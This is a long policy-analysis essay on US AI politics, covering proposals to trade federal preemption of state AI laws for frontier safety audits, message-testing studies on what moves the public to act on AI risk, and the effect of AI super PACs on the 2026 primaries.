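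To get round this, Leicht (2026) proposes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that experts write the technical measure into the popular one, so that legislators can't easily cut it out. A child safety law could require tests of whether a model deceives or flatters its users, rather than only set an age limit. The same tendencies would be dangerous in a much more powerful system, so the same kind of test bears on both dangers. That makes this a better link than the one from teenage suicide to biological weapons. Such a law still wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

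Experts without popular support have to rely on their authority, and other experts can contradict them. A reader of Leicht's blog compared this to the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban presented themselves as objective authorities, but Edward Teller and others with equally good credentials questioned whether a ban was workable or useful. The disagreement weakened both the case for a ban and the scientists' reputation for objectivity, though the Senate still approved a limited treaty in 1963.

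Renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" doesn't help much either. Leicht imagines "Paul, head of AI security" addressing Congress, and people quickly noticing how much he resembles "Saul, head of AI safety", whom they know from past years of AI policy.

### Trading preemption for national rules

In the autumn of 2025 Leicht and Dean Ball, a writer who had recently left the Trump administration, suggested that safety advocates trade support with the industry. AI companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws because they feared having to follow dozens of different ones. Safety advocates wanted national rules for frontier developers.

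Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* sets out Ball's terms in a draft federal law. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for serious dangers and reduce them. Companies with widely used models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave, including with children. Both duties would be permanent. In return, the law would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ordinary law on fraud, negligence and civil rights would still apply.

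Ball sees the freeze as time to think. He argues that nobody yet knows which detailed rules are right, and that hundreds of state experiments could damage the technology before anyone finds out. He also thinks courts can already compensate people whom AI harms.

Leicht's reasons have more to do with power. He expected jobs and child safety to dominate AI politics, leaving both safety advocates and their opponents in the industry as minor members of larger coalitions. Safety advocates could help defeat a freeze on state laws because unions and parents' groups wanted to protect their own laws. Those allies would have much less reason to fight for audits. If legislators had to drop something from a large child safety bill to get it passed, Leicht expected them to drop a lone clause about frontier models.

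Super PACs would make this worse. Leicht imagines someone from Leading the Future calling a congressional office, mentioning its $100 million and listing safety groups the member should avoid. Most offices would have little reason to keep in touch with those groups, because few voters care about frontier safety. The same threat wouldn't work against child-safety groups, whose cause matters to many voters. Leicht thinks allies might even stop inviting safety advocates to meetings, to avoid attracting the industry's lobbyists.

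He therefore wanted a deal before the 2026 midterms, while safety advocates still had something to offer. He thought Ball's terms were too weak because the disclosure duties mostly repeated SB 53. He asked for at least light testing of models before release or rules for frontier companies as a whole. He also wanted to keep the early talks quiet. Groups with coalition partners to protect could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the bill.

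### Transformer's reply

In Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (2025), Shakeel Hashim calls the plan "a terrible idea". He doubts that the super PACs are as dangerous as Leicht thinks, because there is little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC they are modeled on, changed election results.

Hashim also thinks the deal could not pass. Supporters of a freeze had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exceptions for child safety and then for other subjects, and each exception would probably lose Republican votes, so no version would have enough support from both parties.

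His last objection is that deserting their allies would leave safety advocates isolated. Critics have long accused the advocates of being close to the industry, and a secret deal would seem to confirm it. Unions and parents' groups would remember being deserted, and if frontier safety is going to be a minority concern, its advocates will need those groups in every later fight. Leicht's "alibi reservations" strengthen this objection, because allies who discovered the pretence would have been deceived as well as abandoned.

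Hashim did want a federal law soon. His alternative was a narrow exchange in which Congress would set national rules for frontier developers and override state laws only on the subjects those rules covered.

History gives some support to the idea of a bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically override state law without a federal replacement, and that the major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. Such laws become more likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. On this account, each new state law on frontier AI gives safety advocates more to bargain with.

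### From proposal to bill

Republicans first tried to get preemption of state AI laws without offering much in return. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes their attempt in November 2025 to add it to the annual defence bill, which failed. The White House framework of March 2026 also offered little in return. One critic objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that it overrode state laws in the most important places and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

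On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a real trade. It would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and put it in charge of licensing outside auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors to judge whether they were following their own safety plans and whether those plans were good enough. In exchange, the act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

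The table compares the versions of the bargain.

| Version | Federal duties on frontier developers | State laws that would give way |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft, 2025 | Publish how they test for and reduce serious dangers | New laws aimed at developers on four subjects, for three years |
| Leicht's version, 2025 | At least light testing before release, or rules for whole companies | Frontier laws and some others |
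| Transformer's version, 2025 | Transparency and perhaps testing | Laws on those subjects only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports and audits | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency, incident reports and audits | New duties on those subjects |

Safety groups disagreed about the June draft. Leicht supported it because the federal government needs years to build expertise, and waiting for a better bill would waste time. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. The alliance's chief executive told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

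Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good. His concern was the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. Courts have often considered a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on children's chatbots if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies to Bullock that the draft's preemption is "extremely narrow". When specialists disagree this much about one phrase, a parents' group can't know what it would be giving up.

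Bullock thought most safety advocates would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it replaced state rules on audits, transparency and incidents with federal rules on exactly those subjects. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among its cosponsors, comes close to that. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors drew it from the larger draft. The bargain had moved in less than a year from the broad preemption Leicht recommended towards the narrow exchange Hashim preferred.

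Even a narrow bargain might give industry what it wants before safety advocates get what they want. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal described preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the safety rules would depend on. Congress can override state laws as soon as a bill takes effect, but a federal office needs time to write regulations and license competent auditors. Safety advocates could ask for preemption to begin only once the audits begin.

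The audits might also have little force. Under the June draft, a company could apparently hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill they introduced would make the auditor's recommendations binding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

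Hashim's prediction about votes has held up well. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the election, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption in the June draft was already too narrow. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

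By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these versions. Trahan's move to floor preemption would also remove most of what the industry hoped to gain, because stricter state laws would stay in force.

### The opening after the midterms

In January 2026 Leicht predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a short period in which Congress might pass an AI law, then trouble as the presidential primaries approached. He was right about the deadlock. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Democrats had good reason to wait because they expected to get at least as good a law from the next Congress, and more of the credit.

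Leicht was less accurate about what would draw lawmakers' attention to frontier safety. In 2025 he had doubted that frightening events, or "warning shots", would help much. Trahan then wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had motivated her to support a bill. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties proposed measures on losing control of frontier models after that summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. Safety advocates therefore had more influence in the autumn than Leicht had expected, without a mass movement or a deal.

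Companies gained another reason to want a federal law. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that without legislation, security agencies will keep making such decisions case by case, on doubtful legal authority. A company that once wanted protection only from the states might now accept audits in return for predictable treatment by the White House.

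The opening that Leicht predicted seems to be coming. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, and Smith and two co-authors think the result could bring a federal standard. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill must survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Leicht expected Trump to sign whatever Congress could agree on, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance as a likely candidate for 2028, but this hasn't been tested yet. He also thought the Senate was unlikely to pass a bill from one party alone, so Democrats will probably still need a bargain.

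Waiting has had mixed results for safety advocates. The terms they were offered improved from disclosure in 2025 to audits and narrower preemption in 2026, which counts against Leicht's advice to settle quickly. But frontier developers also had no federal duties for more than a year, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during that time.

Leicht expects the opening to close around late 2027, when candidates begin to compete for their parties' nominations. Anyone who wants to campaign against the AI companies, or against a rival's friendliness to them, will then have less reason to help pass a compromise. Until then, the industry's willingness to bargain will depend largely on the states. If California adopts the testing standards and shutdown powers that its advisers recommended in November, companies will have more reason to accept a federal law that replaces them.

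## Which messages move people to act

Leicht would prefer safety advocates not to organise the public at all. Several research groups have tested messages that might help campaigners who want to try anyway. Most of the tests recorded what people thought or what they said they would do. A few counted real signatures, sometimes with different results.

### How Seismic ranked 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation's ranking, with jobs and children first and extinction last, comes from an October 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They were already arguing for campaigns about everyday harms, so their method deserves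 a close look.

The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which forces people to choose between messages, to find out which ones would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 1,063 respondents each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, or slightly more than three times per person.

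The simplest way to turn these choices into a score is to subtract a message's "least" choices from its "most" choices and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message appeared 3,500 times, and people chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.2. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

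MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten, because many people give everything a high mark. But its scores are only relative. People pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores of the 18 messages must average zero, and some message has to come last even if all of them would persuade people. Extinction's last place therefore shows that people preferred the other messages, not that the extinction messages had no effect.

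A low score can also hide a group of enthusiasts. A message that people chose as the most compelling 900 times and the least compelling 1,600 times would score −0.2, yet 900 is slightly more "most" choices than it would get by chance. A group that wants a few thousand committed volunteers might do well with that message, even though the average person dislikes it.

Messages about jobs had the highest average. The three about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less for that theme. Mental health did badly, mostly because of one message in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Since one message can change the average that much, three are too few to represent a theme, and the extinction theme may have suffered from its wording too. But extinction came last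 or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

The message about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, with most of its support among Trump voters and the oldest people. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised its score. This result deserves more attention than it has had, because help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is one of the dangers SB 53 covers. A campaigner could defend a technical rule with a message about weapons, without mentioning superintelligence or a chatbot that harms a child.

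### Social Change Lab's trial

A trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, the British group that studies protest movements, went further than Seismic's test, which did not require anyone to sign anything. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by the technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to start from everyday concerns, describes the trial. In this preregistered study, the lab randomised 3,467 British adults, had them read about harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

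The index measures willingness to act. The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the best performer at 100 and scaled the rest to match. A score of 100 can't mean that everybody acted, since only a little over a quarter of the participants signed the real petition for AI regulation at the end. The entrepreneur doesn't explain what zero stands for, so the scores don't show how large the differences in willingness are. Suppose zero means the willingness of people who read nothing relevant, that 20% of those people would act, and that 25% would act after reading about the environment. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that 20.7% would act, about four percentage points fewer than for the environment.

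The petition makes the trial more realistic than Seismic's test, but it doesn't confirm the ranking. The entrepreneur gives one signing figure for all participants, so we can't tell whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. The lab planned eight conditions in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects. If the trial used eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and with a quarter of them signing, it could easily have missed a difference of less than eight points.

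According to the same proposal, the lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked extensively with the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion. A group with those ties might want environmental harm to come first. Registering a trial in advance limits how much researchers' hopes can affect the analysis, but the researchers still write the texts that participants read.

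In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act rather than just worry. People were more willing to act when they thought the harm was happening now, and when it threatened others they felt responsible for. But the trial could randomise only what people read, not how angry they became. Some people get angry easily and also sign a lot of petitions, so a campaign that makes calmer people angry might not get the same result.

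A ranking of harms may also partly reflect the news at the time of the test. Participants expressed far more anger about children's safety in their written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok peaked.

### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

Messages about jobs came first in Seismic's test but well behind messages about the environment in Social Change Lab's, possibly because Seismic tested Americans and the lab tested Britons. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made job losses feel especially immediate to Americans.

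The two groups of participants also had different tasks. Seismic's participants compared short messages side by side, while the lab's read about a harm and then considered doing something about it. A threat to someone's income is likely to win a side-by-side comparison because it is obviously important. But Seismic found in its focus groups that many people think it is up to them to retrain, so they may consider job losses important and still see no point in a petition.

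The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that Seismic had no environmental theme. MaxDiff scores depend on which other messages are in the test, so three messages about power bills and water could have taken many of the "most" choices that went to jobs. Of the four harms whose scores the entrepreneur reports, only the environment beat jobs in the British trial. The two studies may therefore hardly disagree, and an American test that included data centres might have produced much the same order.

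Social Change Lab tested messages about harm to relationships but had no separate category for children, whom Seismic found to be one of the best subjects. The entrepreneur treats children as an exception to the lab's low score for relationships. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't test it.

### From saying to signing

Both studies relied heavily on what people said they would do. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, a study of media coverage and donations to climate causes, notes that intentions often correlate at best modestly with behaviour. For AI petitions the gap can be large. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Nearly 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation. The survey then gave them a link to the petition on Change.org,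 and about 3% of the whole sample signed, or about one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

People could choose between three petitions: one asking politicians to protect workers from AI, one asking them to promote AI, and a balanced one asking them to do both. In the table, the promises come from people who had read no political message, while the signatures come from the full sample.

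| Petition | Share of promised signatures | Share of real signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Protect workers | 38% | 36% |
| Do both | 36% | 52% |
| Promote AI | 27% | 12% |

The petition to protect workers drew slightly more promises to sign than the balanced one, but the balanced petition got far more signatures. This suggests that choosing a slogan from a survey is risky, though the evidence is only about 340 actual signatures across three countries.

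Before choosing a petition, most participants read a made-up politician's statement about AI and the economy. The pessimistic version, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced version raised it by 4 points, but reading a balanced or optimistic statement reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues suggest that effects like this help explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI.

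Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Britain's AI Security Institute, studied the same gap on a larger scale in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition from an existing campaign, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

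Hackenburg and colleagues then found that the conversations that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points against 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

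One likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and produced signatures mostly among people who already had. Most of the public already wants AI regulation, so a campaign for AI rules mainly needs to get existing supporters to act. If the pattern holds for AI, tests of which messages raise concern are a poor guide to which ones will do that.

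The eight strategies also differed much less in how many signatures they gained than in how much they changed opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage for seven minutes. They paid their participants to do so, which no campaign can afford on a national scale. But they compared techniques of persuasion and kept to the petition's subject, so whether a campaigner talks about children or extinction may still matter.

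If most action comes from existing sympathisers, it is more useful to know who they are than to average over the whole public. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and sorted them into 20 types by their answers to 15 questions. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these types. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, go to more protests than most people and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older, richer and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI, but they feel their own jobs are fairly safe. A message about job loss might therefore do best in a national test but have little effect on the people most likely to sign a petition. World Guardians worry more about future generations and about AI making decisions in war, concerns much closer to those of safety specialists.

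### What warnings about catastrophe do

Extinction warnings came last in two comparisons with other messages. That ranking doesn't establish whether they work better than saying nothing or whether they do any harm.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the researchers Hoes and Gilardi tested the ethicists' old complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that accounts of future AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants remained more worried about job losses, bias and disinformation than about threats to humanity.

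Warning people about extinction doesn't seem to make them less receptive to ethicists, which is good news for anyone who wants ethicists and safety advocates in one alliance. But the experiments measured only concern, and people can worry about more problems than they have time to act on. Someone worried about both biased hiring software and superintelligence may have time to attend a meeting about only one of them.

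The Harvard book talk of March 2026 shows more closely how one audience responded to the full argument. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, Greg Kestin, compares the answers 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

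People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

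The newcomers' answers count somewhat against the idea that people shut out talk of death. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. There was no comparison group, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody recorded whether anyone wrote to a politician afterwards. In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, but the pilot has similar limits.

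Messages about catastrophe may do badly in comparisons partly because they usually have no particular victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about a named individual raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one that did not come from a real news report, was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

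So a danger that has never happened can compete with real ones if readers can picture one person suffering from it. This fits the fairly good score for weapons in Seismic's test. The approach helps less with extinction, because a story about one person's death describes something smaller. This study also measured concern, which Hackenburg and colleagues found does not reliably predict action.

### Has fear of losing control fallen?

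Supporters of everyday messages sometimes add that the public is becoming less afraid of losing control of AI. The entrepreneur writes that the Seismic Foundation found concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues say concern has held steady at around 60%, and they cite Seismic's own survey as part of the evidence.

Seismic did all its fieldwork in June 2025, so it couldn't have measured a change over two years. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll by someone else. Polls on a subject like this can easily differ by 30 points without anyone changing their mind. If a pollster asks whether people are concerned about losing control of AI, many will say yes. Fewer will choose it from a list of ten worries, and fewer still will mention it unprompted.

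The steady figure is safer to rely on, because showing that concern had halved would require asking similar samples the same question twice, and the entrepreneur doesn't cite a pair of polls like that. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some polls suggest a decline in concern about AI's harms, and that there is no strong evidence of growing fear of extinction. All of these figures also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so campaigners can't use a 2025 poll to judge how frightened people are now.

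### A march and a petition

The entrepreneur also cites evidence from real behaviour. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, its largest so far. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended soon afterwards. The entrepreneur says this gap shows in people's behaviour what Social Change Lab's trial found.

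The comparison between marchers and signatures is weak, mainly because marching takes a day and perhaps a train fare, whereas signing a petition takes a minute. If a hundred people will sign for every one who will march, 300 marchers represent more commitment than 1,800 signatures.

The two campaigns also had very different chances of success. Local officials can refuse permission for a building, and people in a small town know who those officials are. No one in London could have ended the race to build superintelligence that afternoon, however many people had come. The Pennsylvania petition might have done well because its signers could expect to win, and a local campaign unrelated to AI might have done just as well. The entrepreneur also picked a petition that succeeded. More than 800 American groups are fighting data centres, and some of their petitions must have failed.

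It isn't clear that the London marchers came because of extinction. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), which seems to concern the same march, lists PauseAI beside Pull the Plug, a group that wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI affects their lives. If several groups brought supporters, fewer than 300 people marched against extinction, which would help the entrepreneur's case. But the turnout would then measure the appeal of a mixed protest.

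A fairer comparison would be between two easy actions. ControlAI's British supporters have sent their representatives just over 10,000 emails, several times the number of signatures in Pennsylvania, though the emails came from a whole country rather than one town. The number of groups is stronger evidence for the entrepreneur's view. People in 49 states have formed groups to oppose data centres, mostly without help from national campaigners, and nothing comparable exists for extinction risk.

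### From one harm to another

Safety advocates who hope for help from opponents of data centres need to know whether worrying about one harm from AI makes people support rules against another.

The closest evidence comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, in which Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The negative version described how much electricity AI uses and the emissions from training it. Half of its readers got it as a scientist's words and half as a news report, but the presentation made almost no difference.

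The researchers then asked how likely people were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing averaged about 42. Reading the negative text raised the average by 5.4 points, less than 3% of the scale's range. The effect was just statistically significant by the usual standard, and would have narrowly missed it if the researchers had not predicted the direction in advance.

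People who read about electricity and emissions also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on a similar scale. The positive text had no matching effect. Brodeur and colleagues think people may treat different technologies as one thing called "AI". If so, bad news about a data centre could make voters more willing to believe bad news about a frontier model.

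But the regulation in the question was environmental. **No study has measured whether a person moved by one harm will support a rule aimed at another.** Seismic and Social Change Lab compared harms with one another, but neither tested this. Someone who has read about power bills may feel worse about AI and humanity and still not care whether an outside auditor examines a frontier developer's safety plan. The second and third approaches to winning public support both depend heavily on whether concern about one harm leads to support for rules on another.

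An older German survey suggests that support may depend on more than which harm a message describes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI correlated strongly with whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate, and with which parties they favoured. The correlation doesn't establish cause, but it suggests testing a message that most of the experiments left out, that no American law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release.

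Researchers could fairly easily test whether worry about one AI issue leads people to act in support of technical safety rules. They could randomly assign people to read about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager, lost jobs, a local data centre, extinction, or something unrelated, then show everyone the same real petition for independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. If parents who read about the teenager signed it more often than parents who read something unrelated, their worry would have carried over to support for audits.

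If 3% of people sign, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 4%. Campaigners can reach that many people through advertising. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK in which advertisements for local climate events reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. An AI campaign could use the same method and count signatures for an audit law.

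A second stage would be closer to real politics. Some weeks later, the researchers could tell the signers that legislators were offering an age limit for chatbots but no audits, and ask them to sign again for the audits. The number who signed again would show how many supporters a campaign might keep after a politician had given them an easier policy.

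## Whether hostility to AI changes elections and votes in legislatures

Whether legislators respond to a petition for audits depends partly on how many voters are watching. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the public paid little attention. Legislators had no votes to gain from a technical subject, so they relied on business for information, as did many journalists. When an issue drew wide attention, politicians could win votes by defying the managers, whose expertise then had less influence.

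The best-known American evidence is less encouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked which ones the government adopted within four years. They then estimated how much the wishes of three groups affected policy, accounting for all three at once. People near the top of the income scale and organised interest groups each had a substantial influence, while people on middle incomes had almost none.

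The main criticism is that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group influences policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Middle-income people might still have won only when a powerful lobby agreed with them, but the affluent look much less dominant than the original result suggests.

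More important for AI, Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This is because the American system gives a large advantage to anyone defending existing policy. A hostile public should therefore find it easier to stop a new measure than to pass one.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban drew so little attention that one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

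Opponents of the freeze had less than six weeks to campaign against it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it, as did 260 state legislators. Seventeen Republican governors followed in late June. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians also objected, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it from the right. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, first negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter. A day later she dropped that deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July only one senator, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted to keep it.

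The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to delete the freeze once he knew he had lost, and its other supporters had no reason to go on record for a provision that was sure to fail. The real dispute was over whether Blackburn and a few other Republicans would accept the compromise.

Public hostility to AI was probably only one of several reasons they didn't. Governors and attorneys general dislike losing power to the federal government on any subject, and the child-safety groups had their own laws to protect. Most voters had never heard of the freeze, but officials who opposed it could be confident that their voters would approve, while its supporters had no comparable public support. The vote is better evidence that a broad alliance helps than that public anger does.

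Supporters of the freeze tried again that autumn and failed, and the political news site NOTUS attributes both defeats to opposition from both parties.

### Bores, Wiener and the primaries

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, was supposed to make legislators afraid to vote for rules. Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs, but Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

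According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, written four months before the vote, describes a campaign that put technical rules near its centre. Bores proposed to make the RAISE Act national law and restore the independent safety tests that its original text had required. Three-quarters of his donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy supporters of AI safety.

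Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Fortune (2026) had earlier put the total from all the pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. On election night, Lasher told both AI camps, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

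This result is a poor test of whether supporting technical rules loses votes, although Leading the Future could call it a victory. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who chose him over Bores weren't choosing the industry's position. The attack advertisements also hardly mentioned the RAISE Act. NBC News describes one that criticised Bores over his former employer Palantir's work with the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work, while Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale has supported Leading the Future.

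The race is slightly better evidence about the effect of money. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the result offers little encouragement to safety advocates who hope to match the industry's spending.

In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, ran for the seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. One of his opponents, Saikat Chakrabarti, asked publicly in February why Anthropic had released a new model if it was so worried about AI's behaviour. Dean Ball, who had drafted the first version of the preemption bargain, thought Chakrabarti was trying to run to Wiener's left on AI safety. Wiener had already passed a frontier law and was facing pressure to go further. But San Francisco, like Manhattan, is heavily Democratic, so a legislator in a divided district might not learn much from either race.

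Both networks won most of their other primaries. CNBC reported that by July Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their elections. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only Bores's. These figures are weak evidence of influence because both networks could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can inflate a super PAC's success rate. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A lawmaker who hears only the overall rate may think the network can end careers.

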